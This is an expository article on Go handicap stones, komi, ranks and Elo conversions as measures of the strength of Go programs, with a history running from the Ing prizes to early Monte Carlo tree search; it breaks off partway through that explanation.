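# Handicap Games of Go as a Measure of AI Progress

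## Go, its ranks and its handicap stones

Go is a Chinese board game, more than 2,500 years old, in which two players compete to surround more of the board. When players differ in strength, the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board to make the game close. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap between the players. From the 1980s onward, people who built and tested Go programs used this number to measure how far programs were from the best humans. A program that needs nine stones for an even game against a professional is much weaker than the professional, one that needs four is closer, and one that can give a professional stones is stronger.

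### The game and its score

The American Go Association's *The Rules of Go* summarises the game in ten words: "Black goes first. Take turns placing one stone. Surround territory." The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 crossing points, and each stone goes on an empty point. Once placed, a stone stays there unless it is captured. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour share theirs. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board.

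Either player may pass, and when both pass in a row they stop and count. Under area counting, used in China, a player's score is their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround. Under territory counting, used in Japan and Korea, the score is the surrounded points alone, adjusted for prisoners. The two methods almost always produce the same winner, and the British Go Association's *Tournament rules of play* (2009) adjust the passing at the end so that they always do. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

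Black moves first, which is an advantage because the best spots on the board are still open. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* puts this advantage at about 7 points. To compensate, White receives komi, a fixed number of points added to White's score, in even games (those without handicap stones). Tournaments often set komi at 7½ points, using the half point to prevent ties.

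Players arrived at komi by adjusting it until Black and White won about equally often, not by working it out from theory. There was no komi before the twentieth century, and when someone asked the great Japanese player Shusaku how an important game had gone, he answered only, "I had Black." Japanese professionals later settled on 4.5 points, found that Black still won more than half the games, and raised komi to 5.5 in 1974 and 6.5 in 2002. Handicap stones serve the same purpose when the imbalance is much larger.

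### What a handicap looks like

In a handicap game, Black places all the extra stones at once instead of taking a first turn, and White moves next. Komi drops to half a point, only to break ties. By tradition the stones go on the star points, nine dots marked on every full-sized board: one near each corner, on the fourth line from both edges, one at the middle of each side, and one in the centre. The diagrams below show only those nine points, with X for a black stone and a dot for an empty star point. The other 352 points are empty.

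```
Two stones        Four stones       Nine stones

.   .   X         X   .   X         X   X   X

.   .   .         .   .   .         X   X   X

X   .   .         X   .   X         X   X   X
```

With two stones, Black holds two opposite corners and White can still take a free one. Players usually want corners first, because two edges of the board already enclose part of the territory there. With four stones, no corner is free, and White has to begin next to a black stone or out along a side. With nine, Black has a stone in every part of the board before White plays. White can only win by gaining a little in one exchange after another until the head start is gone. A full game lasts about 250 moves, so a weaker player has plenty of time to make the small errors White needs.

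Some rule sets let Black place the handicap stones anywhere. Area counting scores stones on the board as points, so the British Go Association gives White one point for every handicap stone except the first. Without this correction, the same handicap would be worth a few points more under area counting than under territory counting.

The break-even handicap, at which each side wins half the games, measures the gap in strength between the players. If the handicap is much smaller, White wins nearly every game, and if it is much larger, Black does. A single game shows only whether its handicap was probably too small or too large.

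### Ranks

Players rarely have to find the break-even handicap by trial, because their ranks are supposed to indicate it. Learners hold kyu ranks, which count down as they improve, and strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up. The British Go Association starts a novice at about 35 kyu. *Dan and Kyu ranks*, from Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, starts the amateur scale at 25 kyu, the level of someone who understands atari (the threat to capture on the next move). On both scales 1 kyu leads directly to 1 dan, and the highest amateur rank is 7, 8 or 9 dan, depending on who awards it.

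The convention is one handicap stone for each rank of difference. A 4 dan gives three stones to a 1 dan, four to a 1 kyu (the rank just below 1 dan), and seven to a 4 kyu. If the players are only one rank apart, the weaker player takes Black without handicap stones, and White receives no komi. Handicaps above nine stones are rare because a game across a wider gap serves more as a lesson.

The difference between two amateur ranks is, almost by definition, the number of handicap stones that makes a game even. If a 3 dan gives a 1 dan two stones and still wins nearly every game, at least one of them has the wrong rank. But no organization calibrates ranks across countries or internet servers, so a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another.

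Professionals have a separate dan scale, written 1p to 9p to avoid confusion, with much smaller steps. On the European Go Federation (EGF) rating list, each amateur rank is 100 points wide. The EGF provisionally sets 1p equal to an amateur 7 dan, at 2700, and spaces the professional ranks only 30 points apart. The whole professional scale therefore covers 240 points, or about two and a half amateur ranks.

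| Rank | EGF rating | Handicap against a 1p, by the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | receives 26 stones (far outside normal play) |
| 10 kyu | 1100 | receives 16 stones (outside normal play) |
| 1 kyu | 2000 | receives 7 stones |
| 1 dan | 2100 | receives 6 stones |
| 4 dan | 2400 | receives 3 stones |
| 7 dan | 2700 | even game |
| 9p | 2940 | gives 2 or 3 stones |

Professional ranks also reflect tournament achievement more than current strength, and 9p is the highest rank, so the best player in the world shares it with many who are clearly weaker. "Four stones from a 9p" is therefore a rough measurement, which could be off by a stone depending on the professional's current strength.

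### Elo ratings

The other way to measure a gap is to leave the starting position alone and count wins. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master in the United States, devised the standard method for chess, and Go researchers have used it for programs too. Each player has a rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

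For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 gives 0.64, a 64% chance. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists the same figure in its official table for any lead between 99 and 106 points. Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%, which is ten wins for every loss. In chess, P is an expected score because a draw counts as half a win, but Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so P is the chance of winning.

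The formula assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B four times for every loss, and B does the same to C, the model expects A to beat C sixteen times for every loss, or 94.1% of the time. When odds multiply, their logarithms add, and a rating is one of these logarithms in convenient units. The units are partly a historical accident. According to the course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), American chess already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a one-class advantage to mean a 75% chance of winning. Putting 400 in the exponent gives 76%, which was close enough to his target.

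Odds need not multiply in this way. The main alternative, described in Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016), uses the normal distribution and gives A a 95.4% chance against C in the same example. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the formula above on about 2.1 million tournament chess games and found it largely accurate, though weaker players did somewhat better against strong ones than it predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, the favourites instead did better than predicted. So a rating gap, at least a large one, may not imply quite the same chance of winning between two programs as between two people.

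Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players whose results connect them. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. Go ratings are easy to misread because several of them look like Elo ratings but are not. The EGF uses its own formula to convert ratings into winning chances. A 1 dan is rated 100 points above a 1 kyu, and a 7 dan is rated 100 points above a 6 dan, but under this formula the 1 dan wins about 64% of even games and the 7 dan about 75%.

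### Benchmarks and the question of the stones

Games without a handicap are a poor measure of strength when the gap between players is wide. A player 800 Elo points ahead of an opponent should win 99% of the time and a player 1,200 points ahead 99.9%, so it would be hard to distinguish the two from a hundred games each against the same opponent. With the right handicap, each would win near 50% of its games, the rate at which every game carries the most information, and the difference between them would show up in the number of stones.

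AI researchers have the same trouble with their benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task or set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring, that researchers use to compare different systems. Many benchmarks give a score out of 100. A pass/fail benchmark only records whether a system reached a single threshold.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. When only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which later progress may undo. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. If the test is a good one, saturation may simply mean that the task is solved, so it isn't always a failure. But the test can no longer rank the systems that pass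 it.

Developers tend to stop reporting saturated benchmarks. *MMLU*, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, is a current example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that several leading models have scored above 90 on it, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without an *MMLU* score. Saturation is a likely reason, though a developer can also leave out a score because of cost or because it is unflattering.

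The obvious pass/fail benchmark for Go was whether a program could beat a professional in an even game on the full board. The first Go program dates from 1968, and for 47 years every program failed this test, even as programs improved from hopeless beginners to strong amateurs and one of them, Crazy Stone, beat professionals with handicaps of eight, seven and finally four stones. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo passed by beating Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional. Every leading program since has passed too, regardless of differences in strength. In the terms of Akhtar and colleagues, the test went from stagnation to saturation almost overnight, and it was informative only when the result changed.

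Handicaps set many thresholds instead of one, so the number of stones a program needs, or can give, might track its improvement steadily where a yes/no test cannot. The convention of one stone per rank is a reason to expect this. But that convention developed among human amateurs, mostly a few ranks apart, and may not hold when a program plays a professional at a nine-stone handicap.

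## The steps of the handicap scale and what each is worth

The number of stones is a useful measure only if the steps are small enough to show progress and each step has a known value. Adjusting komi can make the steps as small as needed. Their value is harder to determine. A stone is always worth about 14 points, but 14 points change the result far more often between strong players than between weak ones.

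### Steps smaller than a stone

The traditional scale goes from a game without komi straight to two stones, because a one-stone handicap would be Black's ordinary opening move. Komi can divide these steps. If two stones are slightly too few and three slightly too many, Black can take two stones and a few points of reverse komi.

An annual match in Japan has used handicap steps of a quarter of a stone. It pairs the professional and amateur holders of the Honinbo, one of the country's major titles. From the 21st match on, the organisers raised the handicap by one step after an amateur loss and lowered it by one step after an amateur win. According to the Nihon Ki-in, the amateurs started with 5.5 points of reverse komi and once got it down to 2.5, three wins short of an even game. Cho Chikun then began ten years as the professional Honinbo, and his wins pushed the handicap up to three stones.

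By the 43rd match, in December 2005, the handicap was two stones and 6.5 points of reverse komi. The amateur, Hiraoka Satoshi, beat Takao Shinji by five points. Takao was ahead on the board, so he would have won with the same moves if the handicap had been two stones without the reverse komi.

The quarter-stones in this match varied in size. With the 5.5-point komi of the time, going from 2.5 points of reverse komi to an even game is a shift of 8 points in three steps, or just under 3 points each. But if Hiraoka had lost, the next amateur would have taken three stones, and at 14 points a stone that step is more than 7 points. The old valuation of a stone may explain the difference. In a forum thread begun by Vargo (2020), *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Bill Spight recalls that professionals used to value a stone at 10 points, which would make the step 3.5 points.

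One point of komi is worth about a fourteenth of a stone. Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* cites a statistic that, among professionals, one point changes Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. That is too little to notice in a match of normal length, so komi can adjust the difficulty more finely than most matches could measure.

Komi matters even more on small boards, where one stone is a very large step. The games site PlayStrategy counts one stone on a 9 by 9 board as six ranks and adjusts komi by 1.5 points for each rank in between. White gets 5.5 points against an equal player, 4 against a player one rank weaker, and 1 against a player three ranks weaker. At four ranks, Black takes two stones and White's komi rises to 8.5 points.

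### Why n stones are worth n − ½

A handicap of n stones is worth about n − 0.5 stones. antti (2020), in *Table: Values of handicap stone settings*, explains why by considering how much Black would lose by passing on the first move.

Suppose fair komi is 7 points. An even game then starts with Black to move and White 7 points ahead. If Black passes, White has both the move and the 7 points. For the game to be fair again, Black would need to be 7 points ahead, as compensation for moving second. The pass therefore lost Black 14 points, or twice komi. A handicap stone is worth the same amount, because it amounts to a free move at the start of the game.

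In a game without komi, Black gains the 7 points that White would have received, or half a stone. A two-stone handicap is equivalent to Black opening without komi and White then passing, and the pass adds 14 points, or one stone. A two-stone handicap is therefore worth one and a half stones, a three-stone handicap is worth two and a half, and an n-stone handicap is worth n − ½.

As a result, handicaps can't simply be added together. Suppose A and B win equally often when A takes White without komi, and B and C win equally often when B does. A is then half a stone better than B and a full stone, or 14 points, better than C. But if each of these gaps counts as one rank, A has to give C two stones, which are worth 21 points, so C gets 7 points too many.

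Rating systems usually avoid this by making each rank a full stone wide, but then the customary handicap is half a stone too small. In the EGF's rating formula, H handicap stones reduce the rating gap by 100(H − 0.5) points. In the EGF's example, a player rated 1850 receives five stones from a player rated 2400. The stones cancel 450 of the 550 points, so the weaker player is still 100 points behind and should win only 25% of the time. The EGF replaced most of this formula in 2021 but kept the half-stone deduction, as jlt and gennan confirm in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

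Players could correct the shortfall with 7 points of reverse komi. Alternatively, Spight suggests in *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities* that a player one rank weaker could take two stones in half the games and play Black without komi in the other half, which averages one full stone.

*BayRate* (Waldron, 2010), a program for American Go Association ratings, counts a game without komi as half a stone but two handicap stones as two full stones. A win in a two-stone handicap game therefore implies a strength gap half a stone wider in *BayRate* than under the European formula.

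### The value of a stone in points

KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any professional, estimates the final score of a game as well as each side's winning chances. To find the value of each handicap, antti put the stones on the board and changed White's komi until KataGo rated the game as even. The last column gives the result divided by n − ½.

| Handicap | Komi that makes the game even | Points added by the last stone | Points per stone |
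|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 21.5 | about 15 | 14.3 |
| 3 stones | 35 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 stones | 51.5 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| 5 stones | 64 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| 6 stones | 79.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 7 stones | 92 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| 8 stones | 108 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 9 stones | 122.5 | 14.5 | 14.4 |

The last column barely changes, which is good evidence for the n − ½ rule. Dividing by n instead would give 10.8 points per stone at two stones and 13.6 at nine.

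Individual stones differ in value. The fourth stone takes the last free corner, which White badly wants, and adds 16.5 points. Going from four stones to five, or from six to seven, puts a stone in the centre and adds only 12.5 points.

The estimated value of each stone depends on the method, and balancing the game with komi is better than leaving komi at zero. In *Fun with sanrensei*, gennan and Uberdude discussed KataGo's zero-komi estimates, which put the fifth stone at only 4 points and the ninth at 19. In the same thread, xela found that the fifth stone was worth 3 points with zero komi and 10 when komi kept the game balanced. With two stones and no komi, KataGo already gives Black a 97% chance of winning, and its score estimates are less reliable in such lopsided positions. In antti's first attempt, KataGo put Black about 111 points ahead with nine stones, but when White received 110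 points, its evaluation still clearly favored Black.

Human games suggest a similar value. In 1976 Spight estimated about 13¾ points per stone from handicap games between professionals, and the value per stone was roughly constant up to nine stones. Nick Wedd's 1991 estimate, quoted in the forum thread *How much points komi needs to be to make handicap games back to even?*, was just over 15. Even games provide a check on the first half-stone. White won 50.48% of 4,208 Japanese professional games played in 2018 with a komi of 6.5, according to Nihon Ki-in figures quoted by sorin in *The size of komi*. If 6.5 points is almost exactly fair compensation for half a stone, a full stone is worth about 13.

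An extra stone is worth about 14 points in strong play. It would not necessarily put two beginners 14 points apart, since each may lose more than that in a single mistake.

### Where the stones go

These values are for stones on the star points. An old Chinese rule puts the third stone in the centre, which leaves White two free corners instead of one. When Black may choose the points, as in the Honinbo match since its 33rd year, the handicap's value depends partly on Black's skill. A good player can avoid the weak fifth stone in the centre, while a beginner may choose worse points than the traditional ones.

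Scoring rules also affect how much a handicap is worth. According to the forum thread *AGA Rules*, the American Go Association makes the same correction for area counting as the British, which is 8 points at nine stones, or more than half a stone. Readers of a match report that gives only the number of stones can't tell whether Black had these extra points.

The players could also set the handicap themselves. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues tested the pie rule, under which one player chooses the number of stones and the other then chooses a colour, in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015). They used Killall Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping even one stone alive, on a 9 by 9 board. The players were 15 versions of one program, which simulated between 50 and 750 continuations before each move.

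The Elo gaps between neighbouring versions added up to 1,382 points with a four-stone handicap in every game, 1,690 with the pie rule, and 349 in ordinary Go. Much of the difference came from a few pairs with very large gaps, so the exact totals mean little. Still, the same programs looked much further apart with four stones or the pie rule than in ordinary Go.

### From stones to winning chances

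A stone is worth about the same number of points at every level, but it is worth much more Elo between strong players. The EGF's old rating page explains that stronger players are more consistent. A 14-point head start usually decides a game between two professionals, but it often makes no difference between beginners, who can lose 50 points in one fight and win them back in the next.

The EGF's old formula, used until 2021, gave the weaker player's chance of winning as

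P = 1/(1 + e^(D/a))

Here D is the rating gap and a sets how much the gap matters. When D equals a, the stronger player wins about 2.7 games for every loss. The EGF set a at 200 for a 20 kyu and reduced it steadily to 70 for a 7 dan, so the same 100-point gap meant more at the top. (The formula also had a small correction to stop ratings drifting down over the years.)

By 2020 the EGF had two decades of results to test this against. A panel of volunteers, whose report is EGF's *Rating System Commission* (2020), recommended new parameters to fit the observed winning rates and to correct a slow fall in ratings. The revised EGF formula first converts each rating r into

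β(r) = −7 ln(3300 − r)

and then puts the difference between the two β values into the usual Elo-type curve. This simplifies to a rule that is easy to use by hand:

wins per loss for the stronger player = ((3300 − weaker rating)/(3300 − stronger rating))^7

The winning chances depend on how far each player's rating is from 3300. A gap of 100 points is a much larger fraction of that distance for a professional than for a beginner. The table shows the chances both formulas give for two players exactly one stone apart in an even game, converted into Elo points.

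| Weaker player | Stronger player wins, old formula | Elo per stone, old | Stronger player wins, revised formula | Elo per stone, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 62% | 87 | 56% | 39 |
| 10 kyu | 66% | 116 | 58% | 57 |
| 1 kyu | 72% | 165 | 64% | 97 |
| 4 dan | 76% | 204 | 70% | 143 |
| 6 dan | 79% | 232 | 75% | 187 |
| 7 dan | 81% | 248 | 78% | 222 |

In both versions a stone is worth more Elo as players improve, but the revised figures are lower throughout, especially for weak players. They may be too low in places. For example, the revised formula gives a 5 dan a 28% chance of beating someone one grade stronger, while the Commission put it at around 20%.

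Suppose two Go programs each improve by one stone. The first program's rating rises from 2033 to 2133, roughly from 1 kyu to 1 dan. Its distance from 3300 shrinks from 1,267 to 1,167, and (1267/1167)^7 is 1.78. The new version therefore wins 1.78 games against the old one for every loss, or 64% of the time, a gain of 100 Elo points. The second program's rating rises from 2640 to 2740, from a strong 6 dan to just above 7 dan. Since (660/560)^7 is 3.16, its new version wins 76% of the time, a gain of 200 Elo points.

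The two programs made the same progress measured in stones, but the second made twice as much measured in Elo. Likewise, a program that gained 100 Elo every year would gain a whole stone a year near 1 dan but only half a stone near 7 dan, so its curve in stones would flatten even though its progress in Elo stayed steady.

The estimates Labelle collected from other sources range from about 50 Elo per stone on the Pandanet server, where the typical player is about 4 kyu, to 302 for professionals. The professional figure comes from multiplying the effect of one point of komi by 14, which Labelle calls a bold extrapolation. The American Go Association uses about 270 at every level, and Labelle considers this clearly too high for weak players.

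The revised European formula stops working at a rating of 3300, where a stone would be worth infinitely many Elo points. That rating is 13 dan on the EGF scale, the same rank Labelle's list gives for perfect play.

Adding stones to a game is assumed to change the winning chances in the same way as closing the gap in rank. *Rating System Math*, which describes the ratings on the Go server KGS, subtracts one rank from White for every handicap stone but warns that the effect is probably not linear beyond a few stones. In *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, uPWarrior gives an example. When a 2 dan takes five stones and 6.5 points of reverse komi from a 7 dan, the system predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side. With a sixth stone, it predicts 79% for Black, and uPWarrior doubts that one more stone could matter so much.

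### Does the customary handicap make games even?

In *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, Mori (2016) used the sharp boundaries between ranks on KGS to estimate the effect of a handicap stone. Comparing handicap games with even games does not isolate this effect, because the players who take handicaps are weaker than their opponents.

The server sets an even game when a 1 dan plays another 1 dan, and a game without komi when a 1 dan plays a 1 kyu. An opponent barely good enough to be 1 dan is almost as strong as one just short of it at 1 kyu, so if White's winning rate drops sharply between such opponents, the likely cause is the handicap. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cutoff, where little else should differ.

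Mori collected the public games of 1,775 active players and their opponents from March 2013 to May 2014. KGS showed players' exact ratings only as graphs, so Mori recovered the numbers from the graphs' pixels. After removing games with unstable ratings or unusual handicaps, Mori had 895,050 games by 47,348 players.

| Change in the handicap | Fall in White's chance of winning (percentage points) |
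|---|---|
| Even game to no komi | about 25 to 30 |
| No komi to two stones | about 30 to 45 |
| Two stones to three | about 20 to 30 |
| Three stones to four | about 20 to 50 |

The step to two stones is larger than the removal of komi, as the n − ½ rule predicts, but less than twice as large. The third stone adds less, and Mori suggests this is because White can take a free corner in both two-stone and three-stone games. In KataGo's point values, the third stone is also worth less than the second or fourth. Fewer people played at four stones, so the estimate of the fourth stone's effect is too imprecise to conclude much from.

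The sizes are harder to accept. Under the revised EGF formula, half a stone should lower White's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points around 1 kyu and 15 around 7 dan, but Mori finds a drop of 25 to 30 points from removing komi. The players and time limits were different, and errors in the ratings are a known problem for this method. Mori left out the 25,926 games in which the recovered ratings contradicted the handicap. The figures are better evidence that each step has a large effect than of its exact size.

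Mori's other main result is visible in the raw game results. White won more often at larger handicaps, at every level of play, so the customary handicap fell further short of making the games even as the gap between the players grew. Random errors in the ratings would tend to have the opposite effect, because some players who look far apart are really closer, and for them the handicap would be too generous to Black.

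Other records also show White with the advantage, but they don't show it growing. OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021), from another large Go server, reports that Black won about 43.3% of properly handicapped games across most ranks, and puts the European figure for one-rank handicaps at 42 to 43%. These rates are almost exactly what a missing half stone should produce around 1 kyu, where it is worth about 50 Elo points and leaves Black with a 43% chance. The steadiness of the OGS figure is weaker evidence, because OGS chose its new rank formula partly to make these rates consistent. *Probability of Win* (2020), an analysis of European handicap games from 1996 to 2018, gives Black an expected win rate of 45% at full handicap, but its data were sparse and the observed rates shifted considerably over the years.

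The customary handicap between two ranks therefore differs from the handicap at which each side would win half the games. If a program wins half its games against a professional with a four-stone handicap, it is about three and a half stones weaker than the professional.

### Are stones equal units?

The steps of the handicap scale are nearly equal in points. Each stone from the third to the ninth adds between 12.5 and 16.5 points, and the differences largely cancel out over several stones. But a stone changes the winning chances more when the players are stronger. Under the revised European formula, it is worth more than five times as much Elo at 7 dan as at 20 kyu.

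Human players clearly need more effort to gain a stone as they get stronger, and many people think of progress in terms of that effort. In the discussion of the European revision, jlt and gennan estimated that the average tournament player who plays about ten rated games a year improves in that time by 0.1 stones around 3 kyu, 0.5 around 15 kyu and 0.8 around 30 kyu. At those rates, a stone takes ten years at 3 kyu, two years at 15 kyu and fifteen months at 30 kyu. These are rough averages, and most tournament players stopped improving long ago, so someone who studies hard would be much faster, though the later stones would still take longer.

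Programs need not follow the same pattern, because their developers can add computing power or change the method. A graph of stones against years, such as Nick Wedd's for Go programs, counts every stone as an equal unit. This is reasonable for showing the remaining gap in points, but it is a poor basis for saying that each stone was equally hard to gain.

### How many levels of skill Go has

Another way to judge the scale is to count how many levels of player it has to cover. Cauwet and colleagues put the depth of Go at 40 or more, where depth is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

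Their figure builds on a calculation by S. Ravera from European ratings. Ravera looked for steps at which the stronger player wins 75% of the time. Between 20 kyu and 6 kyu, this took a difference of four ranks. It took three ranks around 4 kyu, two between 2 kyu and 3 dan, and only one between 4 dan and 6 dan. The result was 13 classes from 20 kyu to 9 dan. A 75% step is 2.7 times as large in Elo as a 60% step, so Cauwet and colleagues multiplied 13 by 2.7 to get 35 levels, and rounded up to 40 because Ravera had used only whole ranks. (Thirteen classes have only twelve gaps between them, so 33 would be more exact.)

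The revised European formula gives similar numbers. The gap between 20 kyu and the nominal rating of a 9p is about 2,660 Elo points, enough for 38 levels, and starting from 30 kyu gives 43. The number of levels per stone varies with rank. Below about 6 kyu, a stone is worth less than one level, since a player who improves by one stone wins less than 60% of games against their old self. At 7 dan, one stone covers three levels.

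Cauwet and colleagues list a depth of 16 for chess and 14 for Go on a 9 by 9 board, but these comparisons are doubtful. They derive the 14 from a range of about 2,200 Elo points, yet their own formula gives 32 levels for that range. The University at Buffalo course notes count 11 classes of chess player from adult beginner to champion, each spanning 200 points, which also gives about 32 levels. Go probably has more levels than chess, but not two and a half times as many.

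Depth also depends on which players are included. Cauwet and colleagues describe a silly set of Go players who each spell out a number with their first stones, after which the player with the higher number resigns. This set would have an enormous number of levels, though its players would need no skill at Go. The figure of 40 covers the range of ordinary human players, and a program stronger than all of them would add levels at the top.

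The Elo model becomes unreliable over such large rating gaps. If it were exact, the gaps between neighbouring players would add up to the gap measured directly between the strongest and the weakest, but in the experiments by Cauwet and colleagues they did not. The same problem affects any conversion of a large handicap into Elo that adds up the value of each stone. Nine stones should offset the gap between a 1 kyu rated 2000 and a professional rated 2850. The European formula predicts that in even games the professional would win about 1,700 times for every loss, but players are unlikely to play enough of those games to test this.

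## The record from the Ing prizes to Crazy Stone, 1985 to 2016

In the 1980s no program had a chance in an even game against a strong player, so the largest prizes in computer Go were for wins with handicap stones. The Ing Foundation, which the Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki set up to promote the game, sponsored a yearly tournament between programs from 1985 to 2000. The winning program then played three young opponents, who in most years were Taiwanese trainee professionals about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. A program that won at one handicap could try the next smaller one for more money.

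### The Ing prizes

Nick Wedd, who organised the 1998 event, lists the steps and their prizes on computer-go.info.

| Ing Foundation's name | Handicap stones | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) | Won by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 moves | 17 | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 14 moves | 15 | 150,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 12 moves | 13 | 200,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 10 moves | 11 | 250,000 | HandTalk, 1997 |
| 8 moves | 9 | 400,000 | nobody |
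| 7 moves | 8 | 550,000 | nobody |
| 6 moves | 7 | 700,000 | nobody |
| 5 moves | 6 | 850,000 | nobody |
| 4 moves | 5 | 1,000,000 | nobody |
| 3 moves | 4 | 2,000,000 | nobody |
| 2 moves | 3 | 5,000,000 | nobody |
| 1 move | 2 | 10,000,000 | nobody |
| First play | none, no komi | 20,000,000 | nobody |
| Even | none | 40,000,000 | nobody |

A program had to win two games out of three to earn the prize on every step but the last two. On those steps it played a professional and had to win three games out of five or four out of seven. The top prize was worth more than US$1 million.

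The foundation's names for the steps have caused a lot of confusion because it counted only the stones Black placed before taking a normal turn. Under the match rules, which computer-go.info reproduces, a program with an eight-move handicap placed eight stones and then played its own first move. White therefore faced nine black stones, which Go players elsewhere call a nine-stone handicap. Reading "eight moves" as an eight-stone handicap overstates the program's strength by one stone.

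Even the people running the event had trouble matching handicaps to prizes. The 1998 rules set the first match at nine moves, or ten stones, a handicap missing from the prize table. The program actually played with nine stones, but Wedd's report on the event lists the prize it missed as 550,000 dollars, which is the sum for eight.

The early results were poor. In 1988, Codan's author resigned on the program's behalf in a 17-stone game. Müller (2003) suspects in *Computer Go Game Records* that the author had forgotten the 17 extra points that Ing's scoring gave Black for the handicap. Goliath lost to a 16-year-old 6 dan in 1989, also at 17 stones. In 1991, it beat three young 5 dans at 17 stones and won the first prize, then lost all three games at 15.

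The next program to win a prize was HandTalk, by Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor from Guangzhou. In 1993 it lost two of three games at 15 stones to 12-year-old 3 dans. In 1995 it played three youth champions aged 9 or 10. HandTalk seemed to be doing well until, around move 100, a reporter stepped on the power cord and shut down all the computers. The players restarted from an empty board, and HandTalk won two of the three games, then two of three at 13 stones. David Fotland, who wrote the rival program Many Faces of Go, describes this in a report on computer-go.info. The sums he gives for the two matches, 100,000 and 133,333 dollars, are two-thirds of the listed prizes, so the foundation may have paid for each game won.

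HandTalk lost all three games at 11 stones in 1996, when the human players were quite strong, according to Fotland's report for that year. It won two of three at 11 stones in 1997. Many Faces of Go lost 0–3 at nine stones in 1998, against opponents aged 14, 14 and 10. Go4++ lost 0–3 in 1999, and Wulu lost 0–3 in 2000, the contest's last year.

The handicap fell from 17 stones to 11 in six years, about one stone a year. But the opponents were different children each time, and a 9-year-old champion in 1995 was probably easier to beat than a 5 dan in 1991. HandTalk's results at 11 stones reversed within a year, possibly because HandTalk had improved, because its opponents were weaker, or by chance, since three games are very few.

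The results also depended on how well the opponent knew the program. Four months before its win at 11 stones, HandTalk lost to the professional Janice Kim with a 25-stone handicap. Amateurs who had studied a program's mistakes beat it after giving it 20 or even 29 stones. The young players in the Ing matches had at most a few minutes of practice.

Programs showed little sign of progress in the following years. Many Faces of Go won with 15 stones against a Korean trainee professional in 2001 and against a 13-year-old of about 6 dan in 2005. Neither result was better than HandTalk's in 1997. The 13-year-old was playing on a stage while professionals commented on his moves, and he gave up a lot of points to avoid blunders.

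### The Computer Go Ladder

Programmers could also use handicap stones to measure their programs against each other. The Computer Go Ladder, an informal competition that began in 1994, ranked programs and recorded how many stones each could give to the one below. A new program entered by beating the bottom program in an even game, and kept climbing until it lost. After that, an author who thought their program had improved could challenge the program below while giving more stones, or the one above while taking fewer.

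Adding up the gaps could have given the distance in stones between any two programs, but almost all the gaps stayed at zero. The final full-board ladder had 14 programs and no recorded gap of a stone or more, and the 9 by 9 ladder had a single one-stone gap among 16 programs. Neighbouring programs may have been close in strength, but some authors probably never played the extra games needed to establish a gap. The ladder's page now refers readers to CGOS, a server on which programs play each other automatically, as a far more active competition.

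### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Programs improved slowly before 2006 partly because faster computers helped them little. Processor speeds doubled every two years, but according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the best programs used methods that gained little or nothing from the extra speed.

Chess programs did gain from it. They examined every move and every reply to a certain depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function. In Go, there are 361 × 360 × 359 ways to play just the first three moves, or about 47 million. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that deep search also needs a fast and reasonably accurate evaluation function. Go programmers had struggled for decades to write one. A chess formula can begin by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a group's value depends on whether it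 will survive, which may take dozens of moves to settle.

Monte Carlo evaluation replaces the formula with random games. The program plays random moves for both sides until the board is full, records the winner, and repeats this many times. If Black wins 60% of these simulations, Black is probably ahead. This suits Go because stones never move, so a random game soon fills the board and ends.

In 1993, Bernd Brügmann tried using random games to choose moves in his program Gobble, which later joined the 9 by 9 ladder. *Learning to Play* (2026), a history and textbook of game programs, records that other researchers generally considered his work a curiosity. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter tried the method again and found that random games alone could produce fairly reasonable moves.

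The method's main weakness remains however many random games the program plays. Suppose Black makes a crude threat that White can stop with only one move. A random White nearly always misses that move, so the threat looks excellent after a thousand simulations or a million, even though it achieves nothing against a competent opponent.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, uses the results of earlier simulations to choose better moves in later ones. The program stores these results in a tree, which starts from the current position and branches for each move it has tried. Each simulation has four steps:

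1. The program follows the tree from the current position, choosing a promising move for whichever side is to play.
2. When it runs out of stored positions, it adds a new one to the tree.
3. From there, it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. It updates the record of wins and losses for every stored position it passed through.

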